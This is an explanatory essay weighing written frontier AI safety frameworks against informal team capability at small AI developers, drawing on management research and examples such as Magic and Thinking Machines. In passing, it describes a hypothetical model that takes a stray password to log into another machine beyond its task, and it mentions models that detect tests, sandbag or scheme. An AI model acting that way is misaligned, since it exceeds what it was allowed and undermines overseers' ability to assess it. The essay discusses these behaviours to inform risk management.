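# Can small AI developers manage risk through organisational capability instead of formal frameworks?

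## What small AI developers, safety frameworks and organisational capabilities are

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems that a whole country depends on. Many of the largest developers have published a frontier safety framework, a written policy on how they will assess, limit and respond to severe risks from their most advanced models. Small developers often have no such document and rely instead on people who know the model well and talk to each other throughout the day.

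A hypothetical company of 40 people is a week away from releasing a model. The head of training sits three desks from the engineer who tests for dangerous behaviour, and both had lunch with the chief executive, who will decide on the release. If a test found something alarming, everyone involved in the decision would know within the hour. But nobody has written down which tests to run, what result would stop the release, or who could overrule whom. Should the company stop to write a framework, or would its few experts do more good by spending that time testing the model?

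### Who counts as small

A small developer here means a company or lab with tens to a few hundred staff that trains or substantially modifies general-purpose models. Headcount matters most to the case for informality because it determines how easily people can keep each other informed. Laws tend to use revenue and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Headcount, revenue and compute used to rise roughly together, but they no longer do.

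Discovery Loop, which the former Google scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded in August 2026, is close in size to the imaginary company. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) put the team at 43 people on 2 December and announced $1.2 billion of first-round investment and experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations". Safe Superintelligence, another heavily funded lab, had around 50 people in 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Reflection AI is at the upper end of small, with roughly 320 employees according to FutureSearch's *neolab senior hires 2027*.

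Other developers have trained large models on modest budgets. Arcee AI built its entire 2025 line-up, including a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), for about $20 million with salaries included, according to Dina's September report, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (2026). The chip-design lab Ricursive Intelligence spent $32 million on a model with 65 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens (fragments of text), according to its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this model took 6 × 65 billion × 12 trillion, or about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a twentieth of 10²⁶, the threshold for a frontier model under California's Senate Bill 53.

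Compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, though. Reflection reportedly committed to $150 million a month for computing, enough to pay for Ricursive Intelligence's whole project nearly five times over. On TerminalBench 2.1, which tests how well a model does coding work on its own, Ricursive reports 80.5 for its model and 80.1 for Reflection's much larger one.

Headcount may soon be an even weaker guide to risk, because a tiny developer can now make a model that needs careful testing. In October 2026 the start-up Mirendil announced that one researcher, working with AI agents, had trained a coding model from scratch in three and a half months for under $10 million of computing, as Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews. The agents did more than 99% of the coding, experimenting and debugging.

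### What a framework contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. It identifies nine elements that the frameworks usually contain.

| Part | What it covers | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of model capability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
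| Timing of evaluations | When and how often the developer tests a model | 9 |
| Full elicitation | Work to draw out all that a model can do, so that tests do not underrate it | 7 |
| Weight security | Protection of the weights, the trained parameters themselves, against theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Refusal training, filters, monitoring, limits on access | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Findings that stop a release | 9 |
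| Conditions for halting development | Findings that stop further training | 8 |
| Accountability | Who decides, and who checks on them | 12 |
| Updates | How and when the developer revises the policy | 12 |

Companies' frameworks can all include thresholds but define them quite differently. Microsoft described its thresholds in words because it wanted flexibility while the science is young. xAI set numbers for some of its release criteria, requiring its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. A numerical threshold is easier to check, but it applies only to what the test measures.

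Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take a specified action if a model reaches a specified capability. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, wrote a framework that suits a company with little capacity for testing. It names four threats: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and spread, and possibly help with biological weapons. Magic had not yet developed detailed tests for these threats, so it tied its commitment to benchmark scores, which it could already measure.

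Magic continues training while scores stay below the set level. Once they pass it, Magic must have its dangerous-capability tests ready. If it does not, Magic says "we will halt further model development until our dangerous capability evaluations are ready". If the tests show a risk beyond a "red-line", Magic will introduce safety measures and, in the worst case, delay or pause development until it has mitigated or contained the danger.

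A 40-person company could copy that commitment in an afternoon. Building the tests would take far longer, and somebody would still have to judge whether they were adequate. The bigger companies' frameworks also rely on judgement. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release and can accept whatever risk remains. A company with a written framework settles in advance some, but not all, of the questions that an informal team would settle as they arise.

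### Organisational capability

Management research and AI safety frameworks use the word "capability" differently. A model capability is something an AI model can do, and all the thresholds above exist because these capabilities are growing. In management research, an organisational capability is what a group of people can reliably do together, and more of it is usually welcome.

The economist David Teece observes that money, employees and patents produce nothing until managers combine them. *Dynamic Capabilities and Related Paradigms* (Teece, 2025) quotes Sidney Winter's definition of an organisational capability as "a high-level routine (or collection of routines)" that gives managers options for producing some significant kind of output. A routine is a repeated pattern of collective action, written or not. Teece also quotes a definition from Constance Helfat and Winter that requires "repeated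 and reliable performance".

This matters for any developer that points to the quality of its people. Discovery Loop's 43 people include three holders of the ACM Prize in Computing, a major award in the field. They have remarkable individual skill, but that doesn't establish whether they can work together to contain a dangerous model in the middle of the night. The company is only a few months old, so it has had little time to find out.

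Much of what skilled people know is tacit, meaning that they use it without having stated it and sometimes could not state it fully if asked. Suppose the tester at the 40-person company is good at telling when a reassuring result is wrong. When a model scores badly on a hacking task, she suspects that it could do the task with better instructions or tools. She is right often enough that colleagues now show her any surprisingly low score before they believe it. Her ability to spot misleading results is tacit knowledge, and her colleagues' habit of checking with her is an undocumented routine.

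At a team debrief, she tries to explain what she looks for, and says that she distrusts any run in which the model gives up after its first error. Putting know-how into words like this is articulation. If an engineer then writes a script that flags every such run, the team has moved on to codification, which gives the know-how a lasting form that works even when she is on holiday or has left the company. But the script catches only the warning sign she managed to name, and she may be using others.

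### Ordinary and dynamic capabilities

Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen gave the founding definition of a dynamic capability in 1997. They defined it as a firm's ability to "integrate, build, and reconfigure internal and external competences" when its surroundings are changing fast. It is an organisation's learned, repeatable way of changing its own routines. An ordinary capability is the skill of running the present business. *Dynamic Capabilities Theory* (Nayernia, 2025) presents several versions of this distinction. In Winter's, which is the easiest to apply, ordinary capabilities let a firm make a living in the short term, and dynamic capabilities extend, modify or create ordinary ones.

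Ricursive's work shows both ordinary and dynamic capabilities. Training a model by the current recipe is an ordinary capability. To improve the recipe, the team tested changes on small models and checked whether the gains held at 4 billion parameters. It dropped one change that had looked good at a smaller size but brought no improvement at 4 billion. This procedure counts as dynamic in Winter's sense because the company can reuse it to change how it trains models.

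Teece would probably rank it lower. He reserves the term "dynamic capabilities" for abilities that help secure an organisation's future, and he locates many of them in managers' minds and the firm's culture. He calls repeatable processes such as product development "microfoundations", and he includes in that category most of what Kathleen Eisenhardt and Jeffrey Martin call dynamic capabilities. He also argues that many strategic decisions are too rare and specific to become routine. Maurizio Zollo and Winter, by contrast, describe dynamic capabilities as structured learning rather than one-off adaptation. Nayernia cites several scholars who criticise the concept as ambiguous and inconsistently measured. The stricter definition, which requires a capability to be learned and repeatable, is more useful for safety because one successful rescue gives little reason to expect another.

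In 2007 Teece sorted dynamic capabilities into three groups of activity: sensing, seizing and transforming. He was writing about market opportunities and threats, but the scheme fits a newly found model risk reasonably well. Suppose that, a few days before the release, an engineer at the 40-person company asks the model to repair a failing program. The model finds a password in a stray file and uses it to log in to a second machine.

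Sensing means noticing this and interpreting it correctly. Because the repair worked, a tired engineer could easily record the episode as a success with an odd detail. Someone has to recognise that a model that takes passwords without permission could do the same on a customer's network.

Seizing means committing people and money to a response. The company delays the release, moves two engineers from other work and limits what the model can access. A firm can be good at sensing but bad at seizing. Teece's example is Xerox, whose research centre invented much of the modern personal computer, though the company failed to build a competitive business from it. The equivalent in AI safety would be a developer whose staff spot a problem and discuss it well but still release the model on schedule.

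Transforming changes how the company works from then on. The company tests every later model in an environment with stray passwords, and by default gives no model access to a second machine. If it only patches this one model, the next one will go through the same tests as before, and its safety will depend on somebody remembering the problem.

Applying the theory to risk management requires some care. Teece developed it to explain how firms stay profitable and ahead of rivals, and the 1997 definition does not mention harm to others. A developer with strong dynamic capabilities might use them to release models faster. Teece also stresses that the culture behind these capabilities develops gradually, which is a problem for companies that are only a few months or years old.

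### The jobs that risk management has to get done

Both a written framework and a capable team are means to an end. Comparing them requires a list of the jobs, or safety functions, that somebody has to perform whichever way the company works:

- Spotting new threats: working out how a model could cause severe harm, including ways that no existing test looks for.
- Testing models before and after release. This has become harder, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report*, because models now more often tell a test from real use.
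- Deciding on release, which includes the power to delay it or call it off.
- Securing weights, since a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. The same goes for anyone who downloads an openly released model.
- Monitoring use, to catch people who misuse the model and behaviour that the tests missed.
- Responding to incidents: restricting or withdrawing a model, fixing the fault, warning those affected.
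- Hearing internal dissent, so that an employee who thinks a release is dangerous can say so and get an answer.
- Reporting outside the company, to governments, customers or the public, on what tests found and what went wrong.

The 40-person company may do most of these things without a written policy. A visitor who asked for its incident plan might find that it has none, then watch four engineers take a misbehaving model offline in ten minutes that same afternoon. From the outside, it is hard to tell effective informal practice from a gap that nobody has noticed.

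A written framework is also weaker evidence of a developer's practice than it seems. Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The legislators had good reason to list those duties separately, because a developer can write a framework before implementing it. Magic's policy described two safeguards as examples and promised details of the full set by the time the company had finished putting the policy into effect.

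## The case for a written framework at every developer of dangerous models

Many people who argue for written frameworks, an idea METR proposed in 2023, also harshly criticise the existing ones. They know that a company can publish a policy and then neglect it, but they still want developers of dangerous models to write one.

### The harm depends on the model

A company's headcount affects how well it notices and handles danger, but it doesn't limit the damage its model can do. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen can do the same harm whether 40 people built it or 4,000. As costs fall, more small companies can afford to build dangerous models.

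*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a score is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall decline lower, at 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

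These figures measure the cost of running a model, not of training one. Estimating how soon a small budget could buy a model as good as today's best therefore requires two assumptions: that training costs fall at a similar pace, and that small developers get hold of the techniques behind the savings. The wait in years is the logarithm of the cost ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly fall. If today's best model costs $1 billion to train and that cost falls 13-fold a year, a developer with $10 million, slightly more than Mirendil's lone researcher spent on computing, would wait ln 100 / ln 13, or about 1.8 years. The table also shows a lower starting cost and slower declines. Both starting costs are round numbers for illustration.

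| Yearly fall in cost | Wait if the model costs $100 million today | Wait if it costs $1 billion today |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | 11 months | 22 months |
| 10-fold (upper end of *The Price of Progress*) | 12 months | 24 months |
| 5-fold (lower end of *The Price of Progress*) | 17 months | 34 months |
| 3-fold (a cautious assumption for training) | 25 months | 50 months |

Even the slowest case gives a little over four years. Some developers have already made this transition. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, cites DeepSeek-V3 as a sign that the number of frontier developers is growing. Its makers reported a training cost of $5.576 million and better results than GPT-4o on several benchmarks.

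A small company may not need to train its own model, because anyone can download an open one and modify it. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

That last fact also weakens the argument, because releasing a model adds little danger if anybody can already download one that is at least as capable. A small developer matters most when its model is among the first that can do something harmful, or when it gives an existing model a dangerous specialism.

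METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in template, reflects this. Under the template, a developer well behind the frontier runs only low-cost tests, unless it has specially trained its model on chemical or biological data. So the argument from harm gives every developer a reason to find out how dangerous its model is, but gives only some a reason to run a full testing programme.

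### Limits that precede the result

A week before release, the 40-person company's model solves 58% of a set of hacking tasks. If the company agreed months ago that any score over 50% stops the release, anyone who wants to go ahead must openly propose breaking that rule. If it agreed on no limit, staff will discuss whether 58% is worrying, and even honest people will find reasons why it isn't when they are tired and customers are waiting. They might say that the tasks were artificial or that a rival's model scored higher.

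The same thing can happen slowly, over several models. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that without a defined limit a developer can end up with "risk continuously increasing, with mitigations becoming less and less adequate". Because each model is only slightly riskier than the last, no single release stands out as one to refuse.

Their proposal, written mostly at the risk-management group SaferAI, starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. One example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then translates this tolerance into two measurable thresholds. One is for a key risk indicator, a proxy for the danger, such as the model's score on hacking tasks. The other is for a key control indicator, a proxy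 for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of attempted misuse that they stop.

Once a developer fixes any two of the three quantities, the third follows. Suppose it estimates that an unprotected model with a certain hacking score would create a 40% yearly chance of such an attack. If the risk is proportional to the share of attempts that get through, the safeguards must stop three in four attempts to cut it to 10%. At a higher score that implies an 80% chance, they must stop seven in eight. If the developer can't reach that figure, it pauses development. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist for the gravest risks, so in practice a developer can mainly adjust how capable it lets the model become.

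The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts on, for example, which hacking task a model would have to master to give a criminal group a 10-percentage-point better chance of getting malware into a large American company. They also want an audit function shielded from peer pressure. At a small company where everyone knows each other, the auditor would probably have to come from outside.

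A company that sets its own limits can also change them. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that Anthropic once promised in its framework to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training, but later removed the promise. That promise may be the most important one for a start-up with eight months of cash, and the hardest to keep. Writing it down didn't bind Anthropic, but it let outsiders notice the removal.

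### Planning before the final training run

A developer can decide how much risk it will accept, work out how the model could cause harm and set thresholds before the model is finished. It can also use scaling laws, formulas that extrapolate from smaller models to larger ones, to predict which safeguards it will need. Campos and colleagues recommend doing all this before the final training run. After that run, the developer only has to measure the risk indicators and carry out open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody predicted.

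Delay costs much more once the model exists. Reflection AI's reported computing bill of $150 million a month is about $35 million a week. A company can use idle chips for other work, so waiting costs less than that, but a start-up with one product also postpones its revenue. If the company decides in advance to test whether the model uses passwords without permission, engineers can build the test during training instead of in the last week before release, when everyone has to wait for it and the pressure to approve the model is highest.

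How much a company saves depends on how well it foresees the danger. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A developer might judge such a model safe because it learned little about dangerous biology in training, but a user could then supply the missing knowledge in a long prompt.

OpenAI had a similar surprise after publishing its first framework in December 2023, when its latest public model was GPT-4. Pistillo recounts that later models turned out to be capable of scheming, or covertly pursuing goals of their own, which the framework did not cover.

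### Something to hold a company to

Every developer accepts some level of risk when it releases a model. Campos and colleagues argue that a developer that hasn't stated this level still sets it implicitly through its choice of safeguards, "in a way that remains illegible to most third-parties". They contrast this with aviation, where the American regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Anyone with the accident records can check whether the industry has kept to that limit. Ideally, regulators would set the limit for AI too, but until they do, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own.

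A written limit also helps people inside the company object to a release. An engineer who thinks a release is dangerous can cite a limit that the chief executive approved. Without one, she can only set her own judgement against that of the chief executive, who employs her.

A written commitment has to be precise enough for people to tell whether a developer has broken it. OpenAI's first framework used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" for help with weapons, and Pistillo notes that observers could reasonably disagree about what it meant. He cites a better standard from the British government, under which "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Existing frameworks often do not meet this standard, and Pistillo reports that experts have given them low grades.

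### Magic's policy two years on

Magic published its AGI Readiness Policy in mid-2024, with advice from METR. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 378*, welcomed it because developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it. He added that tests chosen in advance cover the dangers a company has already thought of, and that it is much harder to prepare for those it hasn't.

Magic has promised that if a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at the end of a training run, it will have its dangerous-capability tests ready or halt development. That was a sensible threshold in 2024. METR lists a score of 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models that summer, so Magic would have to do the expensive work of preparing the tests only once it had roughly caught up.

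*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records other good features of the policy. If engineers see a score above the trigger, they must tell the leadership and the board immediately. A named member of staff reports to the board every quarter on the scores and on progress with the policy.

Some of Magic's descriptions of danger are also unusually concrete. One describes a model that would give a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

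METR does not list Magic among the companies that commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities. That matters when everything depends on one benchmark score. The engineers who build the model also run the benchmark, and testing done with little effort could keep the score under 50%.

The 50% score on LiveCodeBench that triggers Magic's commitment is now low for a coding model. Microsoft AI (2026) reported 87.7% for its model MAI-Thinking-1 on a later version of the benchmark. The two versions use different problems, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a coding model that scored below 50% today would have little chance of finding customers. Almost any competitive model that Magic trains should therefore trigger the commitment, unless Magic's board raises the threshold. The board can do so, with advice from outside experts, if public evidence shows that more capable models are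 safe to spread.

It has probably done so already. According to Simplify's *Magical Labs*, a company profile on a job site, Magic had raised $768 million by October 2026 and said in September that it was outperforming public open base models. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still quoted the 50% trigger and the promise to publish a full set of safeguards later. It is unclear whether Magic has since kept that promise, moved the threshold or let the policy lapse. Outsiders can't run the benchmark themselves to check whether Magic has reached the trigger, because it has not released a model widely.

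This is a poor result for a policy with a clear numerical trigger. Keeping the policy current as the technology changed took much more work than writing it, and advocates of frameworks tend to understate that work. Larger companies have more people to do it. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and by February 2026 Anthropic had moved to version 3.0, according to Future AGI's *Frontier model safety analysis 2026*.

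Cohere, which sells models to businesses, covers malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination in its framework but sets no capability thresholds, at least in the version that METR compared in December 2025. Its chief executive delegates the final decision on release to the chief scientist. This approach is easy to run and won't go out of date quickly, but outsiders can't point to a result that would stop a release.

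Naver, the South Korean internet company, aims to test its systems for loss of control every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, using the amount of computing as a rough measure of performance. A schedule like this keeps working as benchmarks become outdated, so it is a useful addition for a small developer that doubts it will find time to revise its thresholds.

### Do frameworks claim too much?

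Collman and colleagues reviewed five large developers' frameworks, in versions dating from 2023 to early 2025, and found all of them overconfident. Their essay, published in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series for individual authors' views, compares frontier development to crossing a minefield. A developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and somehow avoid the ones it can't yet detect. The frameworks deal mainly with the detectable ones.

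Part of the problem is that several developers treat a low test score as proof that a capability is absent. A test shows only the least that a model can do, since better prompting or further training may bring out more, and a capable model may deliberately underperform. Collman and colleagues also found that Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand them well enough, while promising to show that it had overlooked no substantial threat. They want developers to assume, as is common in mature industries, that "we have probably missed something important", and to estimate the total risk, including unknown dangers, even where the number is a guess.

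Most of this is an argument for better frameworks. Stating a risk tolerance would address part of it, and a team without a formal framework faces the same dangers. People could also find the flaws in the five companies' reasoning only because the companies had published it.

The critique is harder to answer when it concerns how the public interprets a framework. A polished document with a passing score may lead customers to believe that the company has ruled out a danger it merely failed to find, a false reassurance they wouldn't get from a company that publishes nothing. A small developer can make this misunderstanding less likely by saying plainly what it did not test. It is less likely to produce a credible figure for total risk, given how uncertain even the largest companies' estimates are.

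Collman and colleagues think even a much better document might not be enough. They believe disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence at the present level of understanding. Someone who rejects that forecast can still accept their point about interpreting test results.

### Templates without the staff to carry them out

Small teams could also copy a framework they lack the means to follow. METR's template has blanks for the threshold scores, the person responsible and the outside auditor, and a founder could fill it in over a weekend.

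The template's two stages partly answer this worry. In the first, the developer runs public benchmarks on general knowledge, programming, laboratory procedures and finding software flaws. An engineer who can train a model can run these. If a score passes a threshold, the developer moves to the second stage, which takes more work.

But that grace period is getting shorter. The template suggests the frontier of early 2024 as an example of where to set the thresholds. If a developer used that example, almost any competitive model it trained in 2026 would end its grace period.

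The second stage requires far more. The developer might have to compare how well non-experts perform safe stand-ins for weapons work with and without the model's help. It must also protect the weights against most criminal hackers. Before each larger training run, it must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the next model will not become too capable for its safeguards, and have an outside reviewer approve it. It must repeat the tests at least every six months. METR warns that even these measures may be inadequate for the most advanced labs. Few companies of 40 people could do all this without outside help, so the objection is strong for a small developer near the frontier.

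Supporters of frameworks can still reply that the template includes a rule for companies that fall short. If a developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the full tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it must halt frontier development until it can. A company that follows the rule can't cite a staff shortage as a reason to go ahead. It has to hire outside testers, wait, or build a less capable model. Some small developers would find that ruinous. Whether they should have to accept it depends on how dangerous their models are, which the tests they haven't completed were meant to establish.

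## The case for relying on skilled people and fast learning

Writing a framework takes the time of the people a small developer can least spare. Suppose the tester at the 40-person company spends three weeks of a 12-week release cycle agreeing thresholds and drafting a safety case. If nobody else there can do her kind of testing, the company loses a quarter of that testing for the cycle. A company of 4,000 could give the writing to someone else.

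People who favour informality can argue that, when a technology changes fast and unpredictably, a team that tests early and adjusts will handle danger better than one that follows a detailed plan. Management research gives them some support, though the researchers studied what made drug, computer and paint manufacturers successful rather than safe.

### Planning first or testing first

In *Dynamic Capabilities*, Eisenhardt and Martin (2000) argue that the best way for a firm to change depends on how its market changes. In what they call moderately dynamic markets, change is frequent but roughly predictable. Managers know who their customers and competitors are, and can rely heavily on what they have already learned. They do best with detailed, analytic processes in which they study the situation, make a plan, then carry it out step by step.

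In high-velocity markets, managers don't know which business models will work or who their rivals will be. They can't assign probabilities to the possible outcomes because they can't list them all. Experience can hurt them if they apply it where it doesn't fit. They need new knowledge about their current situation, and the quickest way to get it is to try things. Effective firms build prototypes, test them early, pursue several options at once and watch live information to notice problems sooner. Their processes are simple, and they repeat steps when they learn something new.

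Gary Pisano studied 23 projects in which drug companies developed new manufacturing processes. Makers of chemical drugs did better with what he called "learning before doing", which meant analysing the problem first and then taking the solution into the factory, because they had deep theoretical and practical knowledge to draw on. Biotechnology was changing faster, and companies there did better with "learning by doing", which meant more experiments and earlier tests.

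Eisenhardt and Behnam Tabrizi found a similar split in 72 computer development projects. Mainframes changed fairly slowly, and the better mainframe projects moved through fixed stages from specification to prototype, design, testing and manufacture. Firms divided the tasks among suppliers, who could work in parallel without much discussion. In the faster-changing markets for workstations and personal computers, the better projects built more prototypes and ran more tests, and started both earlier.

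AI looks more like biotechnology than like chemical drugs, because developers have no theory that predicts everything a new model will be able to do, though scaling laws help a little. Suppose the 40-person company writes its list of tests in January for a model due in June. A team that learns by doing would also try out the half-trained model every week. If the model began using passwords it had found in stray files in March, the team could add a test for that within days and adjust the training while it was still easy to change.

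Teece suggests in *Dynamic capabilities as workable management systems theory* that the degree of uncertainty may matter more than the pace of change. A developer that releases a slightly better version of the same model every month has a fair idea of what to expect, while one that spends a year on a new training method may have almost no idea.

Eisenhardt and Martin also argue that in fast markets, a firm with few written procedures may mainly be creating new knowledge, rather than running on tacit knowledge as is commonly assumed. The tester's ability to spot misleading scores is valuable, but she developed it on earlier models and it may not work on the next one. On this view, her speed in designing a new test matters more than her instinct.

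Eisenhardt and Martin do not recommend improvising everything, either. The successful firms they describe kept a few priorities and deadlines, and some used detailed scripts where the steps were clear. Disk-drive makers, for example, tried various ways of manufacturing a product but followed a strict script once they had chosen a method.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

Teece, Peteraf and Leih (2016) argue in *Dynamic Capabilities and Organizational Agility* that risk and uncertainty call for different kinds of management. They define risk as known outcomes with well-calibrated probabilities. An airline doesn't know next year's fuel price, but it knows the price can rise and can buy a contract that covers the increase. Under deep uncertainty, managers face "unknown unknowns", which nobody can insure against. Teece and colleagues compare risk to chess, where the rules never change, and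 deep uncertainty to mixed martial arts, where upsets are common.

They recommend standard procedures and protocols for risk, and dynamic capabilities for deep uncertainty. A manager who uses risk tools under deep uncertainty may get "false comfort", because success with familiar risks can look like protection against unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's first framework, which left out scheming, could have given the same false comfort.

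Teece and colleagues advise managers to treat surprises as clues, guess at an explanation, and then test it. If a new model does worse than the previous one on a hacking task, the tester might guess that the new model has recognised the test. She could then disguise the task as ordinary work and run it again.

They also see value in spare capacity, such as the extra planes that airlines keep. A team whose every hour is booked has no time to follow up a strange result. They warn that in deep hierarchies, news from the bottom reaches the top distorted or not at all. A small developer has an advantage here because the tester sits near the head of training.

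But many of the dangers that frameworks cover fall between risk and deep uncertainty. Developers can describe how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, yet nobody has reliable odds for it. A developer can set a limit without the odds by naming the danger and choosing a test result that would stop the release. So the argument is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, such as the 10% yearly chance of an attack that Campos and colleagues use as an example, but a weaker reason to do without thresholds.

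Other dangers are familiar enough to manage with standard tools. Criminals have been breaking into computers for decades, and Teece and colleagues themselves say that companies can manage known cyber risk by investing in resilience. The unpredictability of AI therefore doesn't excuse a developer for protecting its model weights poorly.

Fast learning also depends on being able to undo mistakes. Teece and colleagues discuss start-ups that launch a basic product and improve it as customers react. They think this method works best when a product is cheap to develop and even cheaper to revise, so it suits software better than aircraft. Engineers can likewise restrict a model within minutes if it runs on the developer's own servers, though they can't reverse harm it has already done. But once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't take them back.

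Teece and colleagues even give the example of Odysseus, who wisely gave up flexibility when he had himself tied to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. A chief executive who expects impatient customers in June has a similar reason to agree in January on a score that would stop the release. Elsewhere, Teece and colleagues praise managers who override routines when necessary, which is good advice for product strategy but worrying if the routine is a safety limit.

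### How Thinking Machines describes its approach

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had recruited roughly 30 researchers by the time it launched publicly in February 2025, according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*. In its launch statement, under the heading "Learning by doing", the company described its approach to safety as "empirical and iterative" and called for "a combination of proactive research and careful real-world testing". It expected red teaming and monitoring of current models to yield lessons for more capable ones.

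On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released a 975-billion-parameter model that anyone can download (*Inkling*, 2026). It explained its reasoning on 31 July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company wants to widen access to powerful models in stages, which could include monitored use on its own servers, and to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. It acknowledges that releasing weights is irreversible and that it has not worked out the whole path.

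Its staff tested the model's knowledge of weapons and hacking, its response to a wide range of misuse, and its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. They also fine-tuned it to find out the worst it could do. Four outside organisations tested it before release:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make it break the company's rules.
- Handshake AI examined how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide.
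- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage.

Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This serious work shows how a small developer can borrow expertise. Using existing open models as the standard is less reassuring, because every new open model from any company raises the baseline for the next comparison. Several developers could each add a little risk and together add a lot. And because the statement came 16 days after the release, readers can't tell from it whether the company chose its standard before or after seeing the results, a question that a dated page written in advance would have settled.

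Thinking Machines does not argue in these statements that skilled people make a written framework unnecessary. It has written policies, including its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which covers how outsiders can report security flaws. That policy excludes model safety issues and gives a separate contact address for them.

Large developers also say they learn from releases. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles", and OpenAI has a written framework too. A developer with enough staff can do both, so the argument for going without a framework depends heavily on how little time a developer's experts have to spare.

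### Paperwork in place of safety

Researchers who study safety in ordinary workplaces also criticise documents. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", which is what an organisation does to manage safety, from "the safety of work", which is the actual prevention of injury. Prevention is very hard to demonstrate, since a year without accidents may only have been lucky. Organisations therefore offer evidence of their safety work instead, and Rae and Provan regard that work as mainly a performance.

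*Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post critical of their approach, lists the four kinds of safety work they identify. Each has an equivalent at an AI developer. A chief executive who tells staff that safety matters is doing social safety work. Publishing test results for customers is demonstrated safety work, and requiring a signature before release is administrative safety work. Physical safety work changes the working environment itself, and its nearest equivalent is cutting off the model's access to a second machine. The blogger objects that safety is about helping people tackle risk, and that the list leads readers away from this.

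Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrate on the social, demonstrated and administrative kinds of safety work. These professionals often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve, and they had difficulty getting physical changes made. The study also found that line managers put their own objectives ahead of safety advice. Dropping formal paperwork would not solve that last problem, because the chief executive of an informal company can still ignore a tester's advice about whether to release a model.

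*Safety clutter*, a study by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues published in June 2026, examines how useless safety requirements build up. The researchers held three focus groups with experienced construction safety practitioners and observed work on 11 building sites. They define clutter as waste within a safety effort that uses up attention and resources without making the work safer. Clutter takes time away from controlling serious hazards and can lead people to treat completed paperwork as proof that the controls are adequate.

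One safety coordinator complained of a policy that was "generic and outdated" but still in place, according to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026). Companies find it easy to add requirements after an incident and hard to remove them. A start-up that copies a large company's framework could have the same problem from the first day, with rules for teams and products it doesn't have.

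This research supports having shorter documents more than having none. Raheemy and colleagues say that researchers still need better evidence on whether clutter causes serious injuries, and warn that companies may weaken real protections if they cut too broadly. They also cite a study of serious injuries and deaths in construction, which traced most of them to work plans that were missing or ignored and to direct controls that were missing or inadequate.

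### What happens in very small firms

Leaving out the framework frees three weeks of the tester's time, but the company may not spend them on testing. An in-depth study of three very small businesses suggests why this matters. In *Dynamic managerial capabilities in micro-enterprises*, Kevill, Trehan and colleagues (2020) argue that in firms this small, the ability to change usually belongs to individuals or small groups, not to the organisation as a whole.

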